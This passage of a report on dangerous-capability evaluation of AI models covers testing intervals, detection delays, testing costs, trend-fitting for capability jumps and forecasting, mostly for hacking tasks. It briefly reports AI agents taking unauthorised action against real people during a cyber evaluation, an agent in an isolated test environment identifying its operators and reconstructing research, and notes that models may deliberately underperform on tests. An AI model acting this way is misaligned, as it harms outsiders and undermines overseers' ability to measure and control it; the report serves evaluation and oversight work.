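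SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company that promises to test every three months could be fined for missing a test, whereas a promise to test "regularly" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. When they scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025, the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Several of the frameworks have changed since, but terms such as "material" and "significantly more capable" still leave the decision to retest largely to the developer. A developer could make these terms easier to check by publishing how large a change in score it would treat as material.

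### How long the interval can be

If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. AISI first estimated a doubling time of 8 months for hacking tasks, then 4.7 months. METR's latest estimate, for mostly software tasks, is 3.6 months. At these rates, capability grows by factors of 1.7, 2.4 and 3.2 in six months, so a twofold margin is enough for half-yearly tests only at the slowest rate.

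Even that calculation is too generous, because progress continues while evaluators run the test and while the developer responds to it. In the worst case, a model is just below the level that triggers action when the evaluators test it. The next chance to catch the problem comes one interval later, and the developer then has to wait for the result and put safeguards in place. The rule is therefore:

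interval + time to test + time to respond ≤ d × log₂(margin)

For a twofold margin, log₂(margin) is 1, and everything must fit within one doubling time. Suppose the test and the response take a month each:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Longest interval with a twofold margin | Margin needed to test every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 6 months | 2 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 2.7 months | 3.3 times |
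| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 1.6 months | 4.7 times |

At the fastest rate, an evaluator with a twofold margin would have to start a new round every seven weeks. Each extra doubling of the margin adds 3.6 months to that interval. A larger margin is usually more practical, but it means acting on models that are further from the dangerous level.

A faster response also helps, and it requires no extra testing. If the developer has already built and tested its safeguards, so that it can turn them on in a week instead of a month, the interval at the fastest rate rises from 1.6 months to nearly 2.4.

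The rule assumes steady progress, but a single release can be well above the trend. An evaluator can divide the margin by the size of the jump it wants to allow for. A fourfold margin with room for a twofold jump then allows the same interval as a twofold margin. The margin and the doubling time must also refer to the same measure. An evaluator with a margin of 20 percentage points on a set of exercises must convert it into time horizons, or another measure that doubles, before using the formula.

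Setting the margin in advance has proved difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but the company dropped that requirement in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That uncertainty remains, but every testing interval still implies a margin. An evaluator who tests every six months, takes two months to test and respond, and expects a doubling time of 4.7 months is relying on at least a 3.3-fold margin.

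### How late detection happens

The interval formula assumes that a test detects a dangerous capability as soon as a model has it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models what happens when tests are less reliable.

They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and give each test a position on it according to the severity of what it can detect. An AI system always fails tests above its true level. It may also fail tests below that level, because the tests are imperfect. The evaluators take the highest level at which the system passed a test as their estimate, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. (Bova and colleagues call the resulting bias positive, but by their own formula it is negative.)

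How far the estimate falls short depends on the detection rate, k, which measures how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If k is the same everywhere, the chance that a system has passed a threshold by a distance x without any test revealing it is

chance of no detection = e^(−kx)

A system one unit past the threshold has a 14% chance of remaining undetected if the detection rate, k, is 2, and a 61% chance if k is 0.5. When the true level is well above the bottom of the scale, the average gap between the true and detected levels is about 1/k, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the worse ones.

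In their main example, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. If the tests detect the crossing at all, the better ones detect it half a step late on average, and the worse ones one and a half steps late. The worse tests have just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether, even when the system's danger reaches 10.

Bova and colleagues then let the detection rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators had no money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the better tests and 40% for the worse ones. If the threshold itself lies where tests are scarce, the chance is over 80% for both. If nearly all the tests are above level 6 instead, evaluators see almost nothing as the system approaches the threshold and detect the crossing about one step later than they would with even coverage.

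They therefore advise dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities. Tests near the frontier show the trend, which gives governments and companies time to prepare, while tests of severe capabilities limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. If evaluators build only tests near the frontier, they base each new set on an estimate that is already too low, so the error grows. If they build only tests of severe capabilities, they may see no warning signs and cut the budget. Waiting makes both problems worse, because evaluators then have to build more tests in less time and know less about which capabilities to test.

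The advice depends on evaluators being unsure how fast danger is rising and having too small a budget to cover the whole scale well. If they could forecast the rise accurately, the best plan would be to put every test at or just below the level they expected next. Bova and colleagues do not calculate the best way to divide the budget, so their work supports spending some of it on each kind of test but not any particular split.

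The short delays depend on the stronger assumption that each test gives an independent chance of detection. Failures often share a cause. If a scaffold is poor, or an AI model deliberately underperforms, the AI model may fail at levels 5, 6 and 7 for the same reason, and more tests of the same kind would barely help. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since an AI model can be excellent at hacking and weak at biology. False alarms, which the theoretical model excludes, would matter too. Bova and colleagues looked at published tests from METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but found it too hard to estimate real detection rates from them.

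The model is still useful for correcting the testing interval. Suppose one unit of danger is one doubling of capability, and capability doubles every 4.7 months. An average delay of half a unit then lasts about 2.4 months, and a delay of one and a half units lasts about 7 months. With weak tests, late detection alone could therefore use up more than a twofold margin, however often evaluators run the tests.

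### The cost of testing often

Screening is the simplest way to save money. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, begins with cheap public benchmarks in general ability, biology, hacking and AI research. For each benchmark, the developer sets a maximum score well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. Full testing begins if a model reaches any of these maximums or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. After that, the template requires a full test whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months.

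Suppose a full test costs $200,000, a screening test costs $5,000, and a developer has ten candidate checkpoints in a year. Running the full test on all ten would cost $2 million. If two cross the screening threshold, screening all ten and fully testing those two would cost $450,000. The developer could also fully test one checkpoint below the threshold to check that the screening works. That would raise the total to $650,000 and still keep most of the saving.

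Evaluators can also stop a test once they have enough data. When a model succeeds about half the time, 100 independent attempts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and halving that takes 400. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that fixed-size tests waste effort because different purposes need different amounts of data. A screening test, for instance, needs only enough attempts to show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

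AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that can end a test early. It estimates the model's success rate on each task and on groups of tasks, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. It stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough or when the uncertainty has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that in trials with 200 tasks and ten repetitions of each, the tool cut 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned runs without changing the overall conclusions.

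Stopping early will probably save less in tests for dangerous capabilities. AISI used public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and science questions, where each run is short and evaluators can do many. On a cyber range with only ten attempts, there is little to cut. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. AISI suggests applying the tool to finished tests first, then having it report what it would have stopped during a live test, and only then letting it stop runs.

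Human baselines are expensive, but evaluators don't have to repeat them for every model. Once evaluators have timed people on a set of tasks, they can test many models on it, and they need new timings only when they add tasks. They might run an uplift study once a year, or when models' scores on written tests improve a lot.

Frequent testing also creates security risks, because evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards and ask it to attack something. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In an earlier experiment, an agent inside AISI's isolated test environment identified one of its operators and the institute by name, and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. AISI had already taken some precautions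 against this. In October 2026 it described security improvements to its test environment and the work that remained.

If each round of testing had a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, four rounds a year would carry a 4% risk and fifty rounds a 39% risk. The real figures are unknown, but the way risk accumulates is a reason to screen models with harmless tasks and save the most dangerous tests for those that cross the screening threshold.

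Tests by outsiders have further drawbacks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators might leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, and that guarding against this takes up the developer's staff. They think ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person, can reduce most of these problems. They also suggest matching access to the size of the change, so that ordinary queries might be enough for a minor update, while a very large improvement might justify access to the model's internal workings. Time is often the tightest limit. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the longest period in Charnock and colleagues' classification is more than 20 working days.

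### A calendar for one model

Suppose a developer has a fourfold margin and plans for a doubling time of 3.6 months. Two doublings would use up the margin, so the developer has 7.2 months for the interval, the test and the response. If a full test takes one month and a response takes two, it must start a new full test about every four months. The interval runs from the last test, not from the release, so a model tested three months before release is due for another test one month after release.

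| Months from release | What happens | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | Training begins | Write down the alert level, the margin and the screening line. Rerun the previous model as an anchor. |
| −9 to −5 | Pretraining | Screen several checkpoints. |
| −5 to −3 | Post-training | Screen the model after each training run. Start a full test at once if it crosses the line. |
| −3 | The model is nearly finished | Run a full test with refusals removed, large token budgets and a fine-tuned version. Give outside evaluators at least 20 working days. |
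| −2 to 0 | The developer adds safeguards or delays the release | Screen the final checkpoint. Repeat the full test if it is clearly better than the one tested. |
| 0 | Release | Save a copy of the model and begin monitoring. |
| 1 | A scheduled test is due | Run a full test with the best public agent software. |
| 3 | The developer plans to add a web browser and let customers fine-tune the model | Test both changes before customers get them. |
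| 5 | A scheduled test is due | Run a full test. |
| 7 | A user publishes software that lets the model complete an attack it had failed | Rerun the related tasks with that software within a week. Start a full test if the result holds. |
| 9 | A scheduled test is due | Run a full test. |
| 12 | Annual review | Run the next full test a month early, with an uplift study if written scores have risen. Recalculate the doubling time and the interval. |

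The 3.6-month doubling time describes successive frontier models, so applying it to a single model after release is cautious. If screening with the latest tools shows no improvement and the weights have not changed, the developer could reasonably replace a scheduled full test with a smaller one. Tests that follow a particular event should not restart the four-month clock unless they cover everything in the full test. The browser test in month 3, for example, might not show whether the model has improved at biology.

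## Telling a real jump from noise

A testing calendar leaves some room for a single release above the trend, but sooner or later a model will exceed that margin. A jump is a result too far above the earlier trend for ordinary variation between models to explain. To identify a jump, an evaluator needs to know where the trend was heading and how much models usually vary around it.

### Fitting the trend

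If a capability doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The evaluator therefore fits

log₂(capability) = a + b × release date

using least squares, which chooses a and b to make the squared distances between the line and the data as small as possible. The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b.

The series below is invented. It contains eight major releases, three months apart, with 50% time horizons in minutes.

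| Month of release | Horizon | log₂ of horizon | Value on the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.09 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.58 | +0.42 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.58 | 3.08 | −0.49 |
| 9 | 14 | 3.81 | 3.57 | +0.24 |
| 12 | 16 | 4.00 | 4.06 | −0.06 |
| 15 | 20 | 4.32 | 4.55 | −0.23 |
| 18 | 40 | 5.32 | 5.04 | +0.28 |
| 21 | 44 | 5.46 | 5.53 | −0.07 |

The slope is 0.164 doublings a month, or one doubling every 6.1 months. To find the typical scatter, s, the evaluator squares each model's difference from the fitted line, adds up the squares, divides by six (eight models minus two for the estimated slope and intercept) and takes the square root. Here s is 0.32 doublings.

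A ninth model comes out in month 24, when the line predicts a horizon of 65 minutes. The line may be slightly wrong, because eight models don't determine it exactly. But even if it were exactly right, the new model would probably miss it, as the earlier ones did. The range in which a new model should fall allows for both kinds of error:

predicted log₂ value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

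Here n is the number of models, x is the new release date, the xᵢ are the earlier dates, x̄ is their average, and t sets the width of the range. For a 95% range from eight models, t is 2.45. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter. Without it, the formula gives only the uncertainty of the line.

In the example, the line's value in month 24 is between 42 and 99 minutes, but the prediction range for a new model is 33 to 130 minutes. An evaluator who used the narrower range would mistake a 110-minute result for a jump, although it is normal for this series. More data shrinks the uncertainty of the line towards zero, but the prediction range still has to include the scatter of individual models around the line.

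Suppose the ninth model's horizon is 160 minutes. That is 1.3 doublings above the trend line and outside the prediction range. If the trend still held, a result at least this far from the prediction, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time. The model arrived about eight months ahead of the trend (1.3 divided by the slope).

The result could still be misleading, for example if the new model is near the top of the test and its score is less precise than earlier ones. If the lower precision adds a standard error of 0.6 doublings, the top of the range rises from 130 minutes to roughly 220, and the 160-minute model falls within it.

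Evaluators also make many comparisons, and each 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance that a model will land above it by luck. If they compare ten new models with the trend on each of four tests, and the 40 comparisons are independent, at least one model will land above its range 64% of the time, even if no trend has changed.

The trend also depends on which models are included. Many published trends include only models that set a record when they came out. That rule would exclude the third model in the table, and with it some of the evidence about scatter. It would also make every new entry higher than the last by definition. An evaluator can include only record-setters or every major release, but should choose before seeing the new result.

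### A one-off step or a faster rate

The 160-minute result has at least three possible explanations. The model may be a fluke, and later models will return to the old trend line. A new method may have raised capability once, so that later models follow a parallel line above the old one. Or progress may have sped up, in which case the gap will keep growing. The next table shows the horizons, in minutes, expected under each explanation. For the third, it assumes that the rate of progress doubled in month 24.

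| Month | Fluke | One-off step | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 27 | 91 | 225 | 316 |
| 30 | 128 | 316 | 624 |
| 33 | 180 | 444 | 1,232 |

All three explanations fit the first surprising model exactly, so telling them apart requires later models. Estimating a rate takes at least two models, and with scatter of 0.32 doublings, an estimate from only two is very uncertain. The difference between the old rate and a doubled one is about 1.1 standard errors after two models (including the surprising one), 2.2 after three and 3.4 after four. At one model every three months, it takes six to nine months after the surprise to be reasonably confident that the rate has changed.

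### Slope ratios and breakpoints

Once there are several models after the suspected change, the evaluator can fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

log₂(capability) = a + b × date + c × (time since the breakpoint, or zero before it)

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast and the doubling time has halved. This formula assumes capability didn't step up at the breakpoint. If a step is possible, the formula needs another term for its height, because otherwise the step may look like a faster rate.

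The main danger is choosing the breakpoint after looking at the data. A random run of low scores followed by high ones looks like a bend, and anyone who tries every date will find the most convincing one. Ordinary significance tests are valid only if the date was fixed beforehand. The economist Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for the search in 1993. If only the slope can change and an evaluator searches most of a long series for a break, the change must be about three standard errors to be significant, instead of two. An evaluator can avoid the search by choosing the date for an outside reason, such as the release of the first reasoning model, but only if that reason did not come from the chart.

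Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how reliably a two-piece fit can detect acceleration. They applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to simulated data, where they knew the right answer. A typical simulation had 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a quarter of the benchmarks. At some date the models began to improve two, four or eight times as fast. The researchers estimated the breakpoint from the data and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after it, divided by the slope before it, passed a set level.

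With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. In simulations of steady progress, the method still falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The researchers recommend using the method only to flag cases for investigation.

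A false alarm rate of 38% makes an alarm weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really accelerated, and that the method catches 90% of real accelerations. An alarm then raises the chance to only 37%, so most alarms would be false. The short delay is also optimistic for dangerous capabilities, since few series have close to 60 models a year.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Progress rose from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. By their rule, which had a cutoff of 2, this was not an acceleration, although 1.95 is practically the same evidence as 2. They noted that METR had found a similar change that year, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. An evaluator should publish the ratio and its uncertainty whether or not the ratio passes a cutoff.

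### Adding up small deviations

A rate can also increase without any model falling outside its prediction range. Four models in a row that are each moderately above the trend are surprising together, even though none is surprising alone. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is designed to detect such runs. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring factory production, and it suits any series in which results arrive one at a time.

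For each new model, the evaluator calculates z, the distance above the predicted value in standard errors, and updates a running sum:

new sum = old sum + z − k, or zero if that is negative

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary scatter from accumulating. When the sum passes an alarm level h, the evaluator investigates. Suppose h is 2 and the next four models have z values of 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.2. With k at 0.5, the sum rises to 0.6, 1.0, 1.8 and then 2.5, so the fourth model sets off the alarm.

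A lower alarm level detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. The next table shows approximate averages for k = 0.5 when new models shift to one standard error above the old trend and stay there.

| Alarm level h | Models between false alarms | Models needed to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |

With four comparable models a year, a level of 1 gives a false alarm about every three years and detects the shift in about eight months. A level of 3 gives a false alarm every 30 years but takes 19 months to detect the shift. If an alarm only leads to rerunning some tests, the lower level is clearly better, because a false alarm does little harm and a late one could use up the safety margin. An evaluator might set a higher level for a public announcement.

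The evaluator must keep the old line fixed while running the test. Refitting it after every model would bend it towards the new results and hide the change. But if a line based on eight models is slightly too flat, every later model will seem to be above trend, so false alarm rates will be higher than those in the table. Evaluators can allow for this by widening the standard errors and treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

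### AISI's cyber record

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the length at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AISI gave a starting date only for the February estimate, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from new models and how much from measuring over a different period.

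To check whether any one model was responsible for the result, AISI then removed each model in turn and refitted the curve, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This leave-one-out check makes a single freak result an unlikely explanation, but a margin of error can be much wider than the range it produces. In the invented series above, leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times of 5.7 to 6.4 months, while the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9 to 8.1 months.

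Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, but AISI could not measure how far above. Its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and it had few human timings for these. The two models succeeded in almost all their attempts at these tasks, so the upper limits on both horizons were very high. A few harder tasks of the same length could have lowered both estimates, while longer tasks might have raised them.

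AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one. That was the right conclusion, because the models were released close together and scored near the top of a test with few long tasks. In July, AISI called the results "recent jumps", which still did not settle how fast later progress would be.

Refitting the doubling time is a poor way to spot a jump, as AISI's comparison with METR shows. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview only shortened this to 4 months. One new model has limited effect on a line fitted to many, so the jump is much clearer when measured as the new model's distance from the old line.

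Epoch AI measured that distance on a capability index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend. Whether they were unusually far above it depends on how widely earlier models scattered around it.

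Much of the public argument about Mythos Preview came from measurement problems. Some testers had used an early checkpoint whose cyber abilities were close to GPT-5.5's, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Several benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, which hid the gap until harder ones appeared.

Epoch AI found a different problem with evidence from actual use, which can reflect more spending as well as more skill. Serious software flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding such flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same spending. In the curl project's code, which other AI scanners had already checked,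 Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The jump in reports was real, but it doesn't show an equally large jump in the model's skill at finding flaws.

In December 2026 AISI reported a sharper contrast between OpenAI models on a range called Zero Energy, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and both Astra models solved in every completed run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as a company network whose design had been through a security review, with no planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

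Irregular, a second evaluator, found a similar difference on other targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. Together, the two evaluators' results are good evidence that Astra is a large improvement over Sol. They don't show whether the improvement was larger than the trend predicted, because a new range has no earlier results to project from, and a count of completions can go from none to all after a moderate gain in skill.

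### The estimate by Lyptus Research

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, has measured hacking horizons separately from AISI, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours.

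The 5.7-month estimate is between AISI's two. Over six months it implies 2.1-fold growth, compared with 2.4-fold at AISI's February rate. The studies used different tasks, periods and success rates, so such a small difference doesn't suggest that either is wrong. The exact figures are less informative than the fact that two groups found doubling times of several months, with the recent rate faster than the earlier one. However, both measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so they could share errors from that source.

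Dividing 9.8 by 5.7 gives 1.7, but this isn't a proper slope ratio because the period since 2019 includes the recent models, which pull the long trend upwards. Comparing models from before 2024 with later ones would probably show a larger change. The newest models were also above both trend lines, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. The rate may still have been rising, or those models may have been unusually good.

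The token budget also affects this series. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate, with no change to the model. A reader who didn't know about the larger budget could easily mistake the increase for a real jump.

Lyptus's work grew out of an earlier estimate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) summarised it as a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025. In that earlier work, each model had only one attempt at each task. The later figure of three hours is about thirty times longer, for models released less than a year apart. At 5.7 months per doubling, an increase that large would take more than two years. Most of the difference must come from the change of method, so the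 two results aren't points on the same trend.

### Did progress speed up after 2024?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: its general capabilities index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a single straight line to curves that rise ever faster. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, with later ones hidden, and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It then repeated the test, revealing one more AI model's result each time. A more complicated curve can always fit known data more closely, but it will predict hidden data better only if it has captured a real pattern.

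The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the trend best. Reasoning models had a one-off step up in performance in 2024 and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its data best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. But the test also had little power (the chance of detecting a real change) because the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI acknowledged this but gave no figure for the power. As a rough guide, with four models on each side of a known breakpoint,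 spaced three months apart and with the scatter of the invented series, an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect a real doubling of the rate only about 45% of the time. A flat result from so little data is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

The three positive results are not fully independent either. All lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning. They support a claim that progress sped up in those fields. An evaluator would need a separate series of measurements for a field such as biology.

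Even two measures taken from the same runs can show different trends. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments while a fixed second model writes the code. One measure compares the compute a model needs to reach a given score with what a human expert needs. For the best models, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The other measure compares final scores, regardless of compute, and doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

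Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to reach a good result much sooner without improving the final result much. How soon it reaches a good result matters for forecasting how AI will speed up research that is short of computing power, while the quality of the final result matters more for judging whether models now make better discoveries. A headline saying that "research ability" had accelerated would obscure this difference.

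Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the curve used to forecast it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's data with a model in which basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve. It put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in the near future and predicted a plateau unless another breakthrough occurred. On that view, a model that stayed on METR's straight line would soon count as a jump. METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of the plateau so far, but an evaluator should still check whether a result is surprising under more than one reasonable curve.

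### The dispute over emergent abilities

An older argument explains why the scoring method deserves the same suspicion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If dangerous capabilities appeared the same way, tests of today's models would give little warning of them.

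Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. As with the 32-step attack earlier, if a model gets credit only when all five digits of an answer are correct, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on the large benchmark BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. They even created apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

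Later work showed that scoring is only part of the explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, they used this to predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

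All-or-nothing scores still matter for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing. But a jump in these scores is poor evidence that the underlying skill suddenly improved. If even a graded score stays flat, fine-tuning an earlier model is worth the expense.

### Checks before announcing a jump

An evaluator who sees a surprising result should run the cheap checks first:

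1. Confirm which checkpoint produced the result, and with what tools, token budget and safeguards. Rerun the previous best model under the same protocol.
2. Read the transcripts of the successes that made the difference, looking for cheating and leaked answers.
3. Compare the result with a prediction range calculated from earlier models only. Widen the range if the new model is near the top of the test, and count how many other comparisons could have produced a surprise.
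4. Remove the hardest tasks one at a time. If the jump depends on two or three of them, run more tasks of that length before drawing a conclusion.
5. Look at the raw pass rate, a graded score and more than one success rate. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, for example, a reader noticed that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had caused a stir, was roughly on the earlier line at 80%.
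6. Refit the trend with different starting dates and curves, and with each earlier model left out. If the breakpoint came from the data, use a test that allows for the search.
7. Try the model on different tasks, preferably ones that another evaluator wrote.
8. Write down whether the evidence supports a high result, a one-off step or a faster rate, and what the next two or three models would have to score to change that judgement.

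These checks can take weeks, but a developer doesn't have to wait for all of them before adding safeguards. If the new model has already reached the alert level, that decision doesn't depend on whether the trend has changed.

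## Forecasting later measurements

A developer that needs two months to put safeguards in place cannot wait for a test to show that a model has crossed a threshold. It needs to forecast capability measurements at least two months ahead. Other people need to be able to check that forecast later so that they can learn whether to trust the next one.

### Writing a forecast that can be checked

Take the forecast "AI models will soon be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on their own." Nobody could show that it was wrong. It has no date and no measure of seriousness, and it doesn't distinguish models on sale from models that companies keep to themselves. Here is a checkable version, written in December 2026 about an imaginary institute's hacking test:

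| Part | What the forecast states |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The highest 80% time horizon that any model reaches on hacking tasks, in hours |
| Test version | Version 3 of the institute's suite, whose longest tasks take an expert 80 hours |
| Protocol | 50 million tokens per attempt, ten attempts per task, the institute's standard tools, safeguards off |
| Population | Models that the public can buy access to or download |
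| Date | Released by 31 December 2027 |
| Probability distribution | 10% chance of a result below 15 hours, 50% below 40 hours, 80% below 80 hours |
| Resolution rule | The institute's first published estimate decides, if it appears by 31 March 2028. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks, the result counts as above 80 hours. If the institute has changed its suite, its own conversion between versions applies. If it publishes nothing, the forecast is void. |

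The set of models a forecast covers matters because internal models can be well ahead of public ones. OpenAI was worried about Astra's hacking ability while the model was still unreleased, and a forecast about public models would have missed that.

This forecast predicts a level on a fixed date. An evaluator can also publish a forecast of the date on which models will reach a fixed level, which is often what a government wants to know. But that forecast can stay open for years if no model reaches the level, so people learn from it more slowly.

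Costa would also require a forecast to state how many models have data on both the predictor and the outcome, how much of the evidence comes from the same source, and how the forecaster will backtest the method. A backtest applies a method to old data with the later results hidden, then compares its predictions with those results. Missing data limits which predictors a forecast can use. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed ones had no compute estimate. Most forecasts therefore use the release date as the predictor.

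### Extending a trend

The simplest method continues the straight line that the evaluator has fitted to past results. If a capability doubles every d months, the time it takes to rise from level H to threshold T is

time to threshold = d × log₂(T/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that H and T come from the same test under the same protocol.

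METR used this method in the revised version of its first time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), to forecast when models would have a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take 7.4 more doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. METR's central estimate was also mid-2029, with an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

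As a check, METR fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 only, leaving out its shortest tasks, and found that this trend agreed with the one since 2019. This is some evidence that the trend is stable, but it's weaker evidence than a successful prediction because METR already knew the older results.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. With those figures the formula gives nine and a half months, or about September 2027. The newer estimates use different tasks, so the two dates aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from the shorter doubling time.

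### An illustration with a 40-hour threshold

Suppose that a government decides to act when a model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours. The threshold is hypothetical, but the other numbers come from AISI. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours, and AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. The forecast is

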